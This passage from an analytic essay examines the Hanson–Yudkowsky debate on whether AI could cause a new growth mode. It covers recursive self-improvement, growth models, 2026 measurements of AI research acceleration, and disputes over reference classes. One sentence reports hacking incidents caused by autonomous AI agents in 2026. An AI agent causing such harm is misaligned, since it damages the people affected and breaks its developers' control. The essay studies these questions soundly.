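Hanson's guesses about what caused the earlier transitions were mostly about how people gather and share innovations. Early humans could pass on learned skills, while other animals depended mainly on their genes. Farmers lived closer together and traded over longer distances. Industry brought networks of specialists who learned from one another's work. He offered this account tentatively, and his forecast didn't depend on it.

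He was more definite about the next transition. In IEEE Spectrum he argued that even a very large improvement in farming, mining, energy, transport or construction would do little to speed up overall growth, because each makes up a small share of a rich economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so he concluded that the most likely source of another jump in growth was something that could replace or greatly improve human labour, such as intelligent machines.

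Hanson took the size of the jump from past cases, but he picked its source by inside-view reasoning about how an economy works. Yudkowsky could fairly ask whether thinking about the source should also change the expected size.

In a comment under *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky named four differences between AI and the human economy, each of which he thought was enough to stop a forecaster from predicting the doubling time of one from the other. The two could still have things in common. A difference supports his claim only if it changes the growth rate in a way that the past transitions don't reflect.

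### Self-improvement that is "fully wraparound"

Yudkowsky put "fully wraparound recursive self-improvement" at the top of his list. He distinguished the process that does the improving from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but animals hardly ever changed how natural selection works. The few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, mattered so much that biologists divide the history of life by them. Similarly, science led to better tools and more science, but scientists had the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

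An AI that understood its own design could change the part of itself that makes improvements. Machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they wouldn't determine how the system thinks. Yudkowsky argued that extending old growth curves would then give wrong forecasts. Within each past epoch, the effort going into invention had stayed roughly constant, so a graph of progress against time was also a graph of progress against effort. This no longer holds once progress increases the effort, as in his example of chip designers who run on the chips they design.

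Several readers replied that self-improvement is nothing new. One, probably Hanson, wrote that human systems have always had many ways to improve themselves, and that much of progress has consisted of finding better ones. A reader called Unknown added that people who overcome some of their biases get better at overcoming others, yet nothing extraordinary has come of it. Another reply was simply "Human civilization". A different reader thought the key phrase was "fully wraparound", since reading a blog is very different from rewriting one's own source code, and Yudkowsky agreed.

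The reply refutes the claim that feedback itself is new, since better farming fed more inventors and factories made the machine tools for better factories. It doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's distinction, because no farmer or factory owner could redesign the inventors. But systems that do half or nine-tenths of the work of improving AI will come before systems that do all of it, and the people still doing the rest can hold back the pace. The transition to fully self-improving AI could therefore be gradual, even if such AI has no precedent.

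Full recursion also doesn't determine how much each round of improvement adds, and Good's argument has the same gap. Yudkowsky considered the worry that each small improvement might take exponentially more work than the last. He answered that natural selection had produced humans under roughly constant pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each step. That is some evidence about brains improved by natural selection, but AI developers search for improvements differently and may run out of easy ones sooner.

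He compared the arrival of such an AI only with the appearance of the first replicators, and said that no quantitative conclusions follow from the comparison. A forecaster who used that event as a reference class would have to argue that because growth once switched from logarithmic to exponential, it should now switch from exponential to something else.

People still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Two researchers at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for systems that need no human help. The AI company Anthropic used the last definition in *When AI builds itself* (2026), where it described a system that could design and develop its own successor and wrote, "We are not there yet". The cognitive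 scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. Anthropic and Marcus therefore agree that AI does not yet meet this narrow definition.

### Thought at transistor speed

Human brains ran no faster after the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Machines that thought a million times faster than people, which Yudkowsky believed possible in principle, would be a change that neither transition included. But by Hanson's estimates, growth sped up more than a hundredfold between hunting and farming without faster brains. A large jump therefore doesn't require faster thinking, though faster thinking could produce a jump whose size the past cases don't indicate.

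So far, AI's speed advantage over humans is much less than a millionfold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), puts it at about 10 times human speed. Because AI systems also work nights and weekends, he estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

Faster thinking helps less when thinking is only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Thinking 50 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 21.6, and thinking a million times faster saves only about 1.6 days more. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for work that a computer can do and check by itself.

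### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing means building things with atomic precision, using tiny machines that could also build copies of themselves. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AI to invent it. Companies take years to build an ordinary factory, but one that copies itself could keep doubling its capacity as long as it had materials and energy.

Hanson wrote that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the US economy. This probably understates its effect, because machines that could also build houses and power stations would affect much more than today's manufacturing sector. But farming offers some support for his caution. Wheat also copies itself many times over in a season, yet farming economies took centuries to double because land and labour were scarce.

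Nobody has yet built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so the difference depends on AI first inventing one, which would be difficult. The difference might therefore affect how fast growth eventually becomes, but it can't explain how a speed-up would start.

### Minds with chosen motives

Because workers have aims of their own, employers have to pay them, supervise them and persuade them not to leave for a rival. The remaining difference Yudkowsky identified was that one mind could build another and specify what it wants, so a developer might run thousands of copies that all pursue the same goal. Domestication is perhaps the nearest precedent, since farmers bred dogs and oxen for temperament, but the animals could not take over the selective breeding themselves.

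Developers' ability to set AI workers' motives matters more for who controls output than for how fast it grows. Hanson expected information leaks and trade between firms to keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. Workers with no wish to leave would leak less, and a developer with enough of them might need fewer outside partners. But developers would have to set those motives reliably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) mentions several high-profile hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents caused in 2026, which suggests that developers can't yet do this.

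### Where new ideas come from

Growth theory gives us a way to compare past economies with AI without first deciding whether a farm resembles a piece of software. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of new ideas depends on research effort and on the ideas that people already have:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much. The exponent *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

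growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is above 0, progress makes further progress harder, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. If effort grows at a constant rate *n*, technology eventually grows at *λn*/*β*. The ratio *λ*/*β*, usually written *r*, is the return to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that doubling the research input multiplies the output by 2^*r*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research.

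The behaviour of the whole system depends on what makes *L* grow. In a 1993 paper, Michael Kremer assumed that research effort rises with population, because each person has some chance of thinking of something new. For most of history, better technology mainly led to more people, who stayed about as poor as before. Suppose output is *A* × *L*^*a*, where *a* is below 1 because extra workers on the same land each add less. If output per person stays at subsistence, the population must grow in proportion to *A*^(1/(1 − *a*)). With *a* at 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Putting this into the formula gives:

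growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*/(1 − *a*) − *β*)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is above 0, meaning *r* is greater than 1 − *a* (1/3 in this example). Better technology supports more people, who then improve technology faster.

Kremer tested this idea on societies that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The Old World had the most land and people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By about 1500, their technology ranked in the same order. This supports the loop, though four societies is a small sample, and the Old World also had more animals and plants suitable for farming.

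Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the same feedback to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years and then became steady. In the late nineteenth century, people in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people and the feedback stopped. On this account, the loss of that feedback explains why growth is steady in Hanson's industrial mode, and AI could restore the feedback because an economy can use its output to build more computers.

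Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case in a 2023 review of arguments about explosive growth, which considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They thought growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unjustified. Davidson had set his threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, or doubling about every 2.6 years. That would be a huge change, but it is much slower than the doubling within weeks that Hanson forecast. The growth theorists give a reason to put AI in the same class as earlier accelerations, but that reason doesn't support the speed Hanson forecast.

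### When the researchers are software

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that *A* measures how efficiently their software uses a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives:

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^*λ* / *A*^*β* = *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth accelerates if *λ* > *β*, or equivalently *r* > 1. The table illustrates this for a first doubling time of 12 months and *λ* = 1.

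| Return to research, *r* | First three doublings, in months | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | The whole endless series, including these three, would fit into about 9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | The whole endless series, including these three, would fit into about 3.4 years |

An *r* of 1 matches the version of Yudkowsky's Moore's law example in which each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. The threshold is higher than for farming societies, where 1/3 could be enough because each 1% gain in technology supported about 3% more people. A 1% gain in software efficiency supports only 1% more AI researchers, unless the software's owners also buy more chips.

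So AI and past economies can share a feedback loop and still differ a great deal in how it runs:

| | Economies before industry | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds new ideas | People, mostly while doing other work | AI systems, so far working with people |
| How ideas add to the effort | Better farming feeds more people | Better software runs more AI on the same chips, and income buys more chips |
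| Time for one round | A human generation or more | Months, to develop and train a new model |
| What holds it back | Land, and the slow spread of ideas | Chips, experiments, data and human judgement |
| Who gains first | People near enough to copy the method | The company that has the model |

The time each round of improvement takes matters more than the equation suggests. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, growth can't reach infinity at a definite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each new model takes six months to develop, and the first four are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as efficient as their predecessors. Over two years, efficiency rises to 2, 8, 64 and then 1,024 times its starting level. This is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency stays finite at every date. The six-month wait limits how fast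 efficiency grows, much as delayed neutrons limited how fast the chain reaction grew in Fermi's pile.

### Estimates of the return to research

In estimates for AI software published by Forethought in 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value for *r* of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both a loop that fades and one that runs away. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI capable of fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

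The main objection to such estimates is that AI companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time, so the past record doesn't show what researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. If progress depended on ever larger experiments, *r* would be lower than the record suggests once the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power was inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress, which would be expensive, or running the same experiment with AI systems in place of human teams.

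Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, was just as uncertain about timing. According to the LessWrong post *The AI explosion might never happen*, the model's median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

A loop below the threshold can still cause a large speed-up. Full automation would add many researchers at once, and even with weak feedback their work would take time to run into diminishing returns. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which *r* is 0.7 and the supply of chips doesn't grow, and AI still makes 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. Progress then slows down, so this is a burst rather than a new growth mode in Hanson's sense.

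Cunningham and colleagues show how such "growth spurts" could also arise when AI is good at only some kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process free, the total falls from $100 million to $50 million, but AI can't lower it further because the other process still costs $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster.

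### Measurements from 2026

The same paper contains an attempt to calculate whether today's AI loop sustains itself, in the sense that progress would speed up even if companies added no more staff or chips. The condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better software > 1

The paper takes the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points on this index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must at least triple research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point. Otherwise, the next tripling will take longer.

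Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points, and its engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high, and even a fourfold gain falls short of the threshold. By their formula, reaching it would have taken about a 12-fold rise in productivity. They also think the effect per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

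The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a gap that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Most of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one believes the engineers.

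Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, a leading Anthropic model had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours. The tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges, but the comparison suggests that benchmark results overstate how much real research AI can do alone.

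Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Naam notes that in the company's chart of Claude's role in its research and development, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. By the distinction that Yudkowsky and his readers drew in 2008, AI is involved in much of the self-improvement loop but can't yet be said to run all of it without people.

The most detailed outside check appeared on 5 November, after METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to data on unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with high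 uncertainty, and were confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

The estimated speedup depends on the data and method used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

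The doubling doesn't show that the loop now sustains itself, because computing power was still growing, even if no faster than before, and the test is what would happen if that growth stopped. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to what the formula requires over 16 points. But newer models presumably score higher, which raises the requirement. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed can differ from the company's.

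Progress can also speed up while each step takes more resources than the last. Noahpinion describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found this pattern in AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about writing, printing and digital networks, which allowed progress to accelerate by letting more people work in parallel and saving them from repeating what others had done. These inventions fit Hanson's idea that growth depends on how people share innovations, and they suggest that AI could extend the same process by adding researchers who build on one another's results.

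METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Later in November, according to the Substack essay *2027*, OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement. A rating on a company's own scale is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how strong the feedback is.

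All of these measurements concern AI research, while Hanson forecast the growth of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise output elsewhere. Narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The world economy has shown nothing like the start of a new growth mode, although Erdil's 2022 essay, *Phase Transitions and AGI*, found that past transitions gave little warning.

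The November assessment also bears on who would hold the gains. A notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap. Hanson's imaginary UberTool similarly planned to keep its best tools to itself. But Anthropic would have little reason to hide its methods if rivals couldn't use them, and Hanson expected a shared speed-up because he expected such methods to leak.

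## How critics answered: useful abstractions and the choice of reference class

Hanson answered Yudkowsky's condition by arguing that two things don't need the same causes to be worth comparing. In a comment under the 2008 dialogue, he wrote that a forecaster needs only some useful abstraction that covers both. He said that many useful abstractions describe causes in detail, but many others, especially in social science, do not. He thought Yudkowsky's limited experience and appreciation of social science led him to see only surface resemblance in the growth record.

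### A hammer and a mask

Hanson illustrated the idea in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* with a hammer. To estimate how hard it hits, an engineer needs only its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy it loses in recoil. To judge whether it is comfortable to hold, she needs the radius of the handle, its friction and how well it absorbs shock. Someone hanging the hammer on a wall can ignore all of that and look at its colour and texture. An economist predicting when powered hammers will replace it can compare the cost and weight of the two tools and the human effort each requires.

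Now suppose a mask has much the same colours and texture as the hammer. The resemblance doesn't help us estimate how hard the mask would be to carry around, and Hanson agreed that for this purpose it is a mere surface analogy. For someone choosing wall decorations, though, the same resemblance is a deep one. On this view, whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose. Hanson thought analogies fail when the features they rely on reveal too little about the question.

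This fits Davies and Russell's determination rules, but it leaves open which features of an economy determine the size of its next speed-up. Hanson claimed that academic studies of innovation and growth supply the relevant abstractions, and that in those terms the arrival of humans, farming and industry resembles the future creation of machine minds. Yudkowsky preferred to describe these events in terms of optimization, meaning the search for designs that serve some goal. In his post, Hanson identifies the choice between these abstractions as the real issue but doesn't settle it. We trust the short list of features for a hammer's blow because people have swung many hammers, but nobody has a comparable record of economies changing their growth mode.

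Hanson had a general reason to prefer the economists' abstractions. In a passage quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, he wrote that people find it far too easy to invent new theories, so they need to test them on familiar things close at hand. When they turn to distant and unfamiliar things, they should rely on ideas that have already worked nearby, because "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." By 2008, economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many industries and countries, but nobody had tested the idea of recursive self-improvement on anything that improved itself in the way Yudkowsky meant.

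The advice is sensible, but a theory that has passed many tests can still fail under conditions far from those tested. Newton's laws described cannonballs and planets well for two centuries, yet Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than they predict. That example partly supports Hanson, because the old theory was only slightly wrong and was still the best place to start. Yudkowsky worried that economic theory would be wrong by much more, since economists have tested it only on economies run by humans.

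Hanson accepted that comparisons become harder as things differ more, but he saw no "sharp edge where usefulness falls to zero", and he thought Yudkowsky's phrases about different internal causes were attempts to draw one. Yudkowsky's dialogue also treats this as a matter of degree, so the two were closer on this point than their tone suggested. Hanson also said he had never meant that outside views always beat inside views, only that they deserve as much attention and that people tend to neglect them. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give the growth record, and the hammer example can't settle that.

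One of Yudkowsky's examples of a bad resemblance shows how hard it is to tell surface similarities from causal ones. In his follow-up post of 22 June 2008, he mocked people who built networks of simulated neurons and expected them to think because the brain is a network too. He wrote that they might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope it would get up and walk. Hanson replied that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a causal one to someone who understands abstractions the first person doesn't. A later reader quoted the passage and said it had aged poorly, since the most capable AI systems are now large neural networks.

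Yudkowsky was right that neural networks' resemblance to brains was not, by itself, a reason to expect intelligence. The networks of the 1980s did not think, and later ones needed far more data and computing power. Their simulated neurons are also much simpler than real ones. But the resemblance pointed towards a method that worked, and a researcher who dismissed it as superficial would have pursued the wrong approach.

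### Taking the labels off

In 2010, under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how anyone was supposed to proceed once Hanson had said that his reference class was better because his abstractions were closer to the surface. Yudkowsky suggested that they test their abstractions by listing the underlying events "stripped of labels" and seeing how much they could infer about the future from that list. He thought that the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI would then sound pretty weak.

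We can try this with Hanson's list by dropping the words "singularity" and "growth mode". Some animals developed larger brains over hundreds of millions of years. One kind of ape learned to pass on skills. People in several parts of the world planted crops, and their numbers grew faster. Much later, people in Britain built factories, and output began to grow faster still. In the future, a computer program will design a better one. Few people who read only this list would conclude that the world economy will then double every two weeks.

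But removing labels would also damage comparisons that work. Seymour Fox's knowledge of other teams that had set out to write school curricula gave Kahneman a good forecast. Without the label "curriculum project", his evidence would be that some people had met for years to discuss physics lessons and others had argued about history books, which would seem to have little to do with a textbook on decision making. The label was useful because projects that share it tend to take a similar time. Removing a label shows how much an inference depends on it, but finding out whether the label deserves that trust requires checking how accurate past predictions based on it were.

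Hanson gave a similar answer. He proposed a frank discussion of the possible abstractions, including how reliable and ambiguous each one is and how well people have done with it in the past. He added that Yudkowsky favoured the abstractions "intelligence" and "self-improving". These are labels too, and Hanson wanted to know what details they leave out, why leaving them out is reasonable, and what happened when other people reasoned with them.

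Another commenter gave part of an answer by putting forecasts about the singularity in the class of attempts to think about subjects where everyday life gives no clear feedback. The commenter wrote that Stephen Hawking, Ray Kurzweil and other clever people had said patently absurd things about the singularity and contradicted one another. The criticism also covered Yudkowsky and the commenter's own past statements. Yudkowsky agreed that the lack of feedback was the problem but doubted the proposed remedy, a larger and more diverse community of researchers, because a community without feedback can't tell which of its members has made progress.

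### The warning about excuses

Hanson supported his 2008 warning about excuses with the example of the dotcom boom, when investors said that the old rules no longer applied. He asked for "a wary open mind".

Yudkowsky saw this as an attempt to end the argument. He compared it to a traffic sign that orders people to stop collecting evidence, with a loss of standing for anyone who drives on. In his view, people can reasonably stop when repeated experiments have settled a question, when someone starts with an improbable idea and offers nothing in its favour, or when they run out of time, provided they say so. He thought a student's long homework record justified stopping, but Hanson's few growth rates did not.

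Hanson found the description unfair. He replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had kept engaging with them long after the June 2008 post, and had never claimed that one projection from past growth was all anyone could say. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to stop discussion, but maintained that he had in this post.

A third participant distinguished between Hanson trying to halt the conversation and Hanson only predicting that a certain kind of evidence would turn out to be weak. If Hanson thought Yudkowsky's abstractions were poorly grounded, the participant argued, it wasn't rude to say in advance that arguments built on them would probably not persuade him. Saying so might even help Yudkowsky know what sort of argument to look for. Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, and answered that it makes little difference whether people lose prestige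 for exploring an argument or for relying on it.

Invented numbers show how far a warning like Hanson's can reasonably go. Suppose that only 5 in every 100 people who call their case exceptional are right. Of those who are right, 80% can give a persuasive argument, and so can 30% of those who are wrong. Then 4 people have persuasive arguments for true claims and about 28 have them for false ones, so a persuasive argument raises the chance that the case is exceptional from 5% to about 12%. That is still low enough to justify wariness, but the argument has more than doubled the chance. If only 1% of the people who are wrong could give such an argument, the chance would rise to about 81%.

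How much an excuse should count therefore depends on how easily a mistaken person could invent it. An engineer's calculation for a new bridge is hard to produce by wishful thinking, because other engineers can check every step. It is much easier to invent a story about why this team will write faster than the last. Yudkowsky's four differences between AI and the human economy fall somewhere in between, because anyone can see that AI runs on transistors, but it is hard to check what that implies for the growth rate.

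Several readers doubted that the planning fallacy carries over to views about AI. One thought that anyone who wants to set evidence aside should first show that the usual bias applies. Hanson answered that both views leave something out, and that nobody could warn people about overusing one kind of evidence without talking about kinds of evidence. Another reader gave him some support from outside the laboratory, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts who reasoned from one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky had not yet read Tetlock's book. He wasn't surprised that the experts did badly, because he thought they had terrible incentives, but he was suspicious of the models if someone had built them after the events.

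Tetlock's result matters because most of his experts, like Yudkowsky, had no project of their own to finish. But the statistical models drew on many ordinary political events, so the result doesn't show that simple statistics would beat experts at forecasting something with four precedents.

### Belief in a new world

A LessWrong user called taw used the outside view against both men in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010). Taw classed belief in a singularity with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0% and concluded that readers should give a singularity a very low probability. Taw applied the same reasoning to cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them, because everything that has promised eternal life has failed so far. Taw argued that even when the right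 reference class is hard to find, using one is far more reliable than guessing without regard to similar cases.

A record of no successes doesn't justify a probability of zero. By Laplace's formula, after a hundred failures the next attempt has a 1 in 102 chance of success, or about 1%, provided that all the attempts belong to the same reference class. Some of the failures are also uninformative. Nobody could have recorded a correct prediction of the end of the world, so we would see no successes whether or not such predictions were reasonable.

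Yudkowsky objected in the comments that taw's rule amounted to "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time". By that rule, people would have expected the Wright brothers to fail, because nobody had flown a powered aeroplane under control before 1903. Another reader asked whether, since no one has ever built a perpetual motion machine, we can do any better than to predict that no one will. A third answered that we rule such machines out because physics gives independent reasons to think them impossible, not because no one has built one, whereas birds had shown that something heavier than air could fly.

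A forecaster in 1900 who looked only at past attempts would have seen the same record of failure for both machines. To tell them apart, she had to know something about how they were supposed to work. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, but one reader pointed out that he had chosen an example of something unprecedented that did happen. Most people who promise something unprecedented are wrong, and a rule that helps to dismiss them is useful even if it would have wrongly dismissed the Wright brothers.

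### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with a different one. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he compared three classes that self-improving AI might belong to, including one he would choose if he had to take part.

| Who proposed it | Reference class | Past cases | What it predicts |
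|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Failed prophecies | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Jumps to a faster growth mode | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to play | Huge changes in how designs come about | The start of life, the start of human design | A break so large that forecasts from past patterns look far too cautious |

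He then imagined looking back from the future. If one AI improves itself far beyond everyone else, people will say the event was like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say the opposite. If nothing happens, they will say the excitement was like the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Whichever class fits the outcome will look obviously right afterward, but that doesn't help anyone choose between them now.

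Yudkowsky made a poor case for his own reference class, which has only two members, and he effectively admitted this by declining to reason from it. In the comments on taw's post, he also used a reference class against taw, assigning taw's scepticism to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past. He said such beliefs had never been right, and wrote "PONG". Another reader objected that taw had predicted gradual change, not an unchanging future. The objection is fair, and it shows how much a reference class depends on its wording.

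A commenter called Roko suggested that reference classes work because grouping things by visible features often also groups them by the hidden features that determine what happens. A forecaster can't easily adjust a simple class boundary to get the answer she wants, which is a reason to distrust contrived classes such as Yudkowsky's joke example, predictions by people whose names end in N. This doesn't help much with the three classes in the table, because each has a simple description.

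Arguing over reference classes sometimes produces information. Roko suggested that cryonics could be classed with medical treatments that have an accepted scientific theory behind them. A reader named Rolf Andreassen proposed technologies that bring people back from what used to count as death, such as heart transplants and CPR. He later objected to his own proposal, because his examples all concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, and cryonics has to preserve a brain. Someone then mentioned that people who drown in icy water can sometimes recover after a long time without air. By then the discussion was about whether cold protects the brain, which is a question about causes that doctors can investigate.

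That fits Yudkowsky's claim that people can make progress when they argue about mechanisms. But his opponents could reply that the search for a reference class led to the mechanism, since nobody would have thought of icy water without first asking what cryonics resembles.

Yudkowsky also challenged his readers to say how often anyone had successfully predicted twenty years ahead by picking a convenient class and refusing to discuss the details. A reader called Larks replied with examples. People had repeatedly expected a shortage of coal or food to end economic growth, but growth continued. Commentators had declared that one political party had won power for good, but the other party came back. Each recession had seemed like the end of capitalism, but a forecaster who looked only at earlier recessions would have made a calmer and more accurate prediction.

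Yudkowsky thought Larks's examples were good, though perhaps chosen because they worked. He offered nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing, computers and the Internet as counterexamples. Larks answered that none of these had changed the long-run growth rate. Neither list is a fair sample, so together they show only that the method does well on some questions and badly on others. It worked in cases with many precedents, such as recessions and elections, which is roughly where Yudkowsky had said it would work.

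Another comment on the 2010 post suggested a sensible rule for when to stop arguing over reference classes. Face-recognition software compares a new photograph with groups of old ones. If the new face falls in the middle of a large group of pictures of Jack, the software can safely label it Jack. If it is equally far from the pictures of Susan, Laura and Katherine, choosing one of them would be a guess, and the user should collect more pictures or try another method. By this rule, someone who finds AI about equally close to farming, prophecy and the origin of life shouldn't choose any of them as the reference class.

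### How people come up with comparisons

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in the 2010 comments about whether aliens would be dangerous, Yudkowsky repeated his complaint that people choose a reference class to fit their answer. Hanson took previous examples of contact as the obvious precedent. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious precedent wasn't a trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improves, which would suggest very peaceful aliens. Psychologists have found a simpler problem, that even people with nothing at stake often think first of comparisons they don't themselves consider sound.

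In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested this with short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla with featherless arrows and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The researchers wrote several variations on each story. One kept the plot but changed the characters. A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. Another kept a bird and an archer but changed the plot. An eagle gives away feathers in return for a promise, and the man later kills her with an arrow that carries them.

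In the second experiment, 36 students read 20 such stories mixed with 12 others. A week later they read 20 new stories, one for each of the first 20, and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. A separate group of 20 students rated from 1 to 5 how sound each match was, meaning how well someone who knew one story could predict what happens in the other.

| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story recalled | Soundness |
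|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters made students more than four times as likely to remember the old story, but had almost no effect on how sound they thought the match was. A shared plot made the match seem sounder but had little effect on recall. Across all 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between recall and soundness was practically zero. The first experiment, with 30 students, showed a milder version of this pattern, with students recalling 78% of the stories with similar characters and 44% of those with a shared plot. In the third, students recalled 17% of the stories that shared only similar characters and 7% of those with the same plot.

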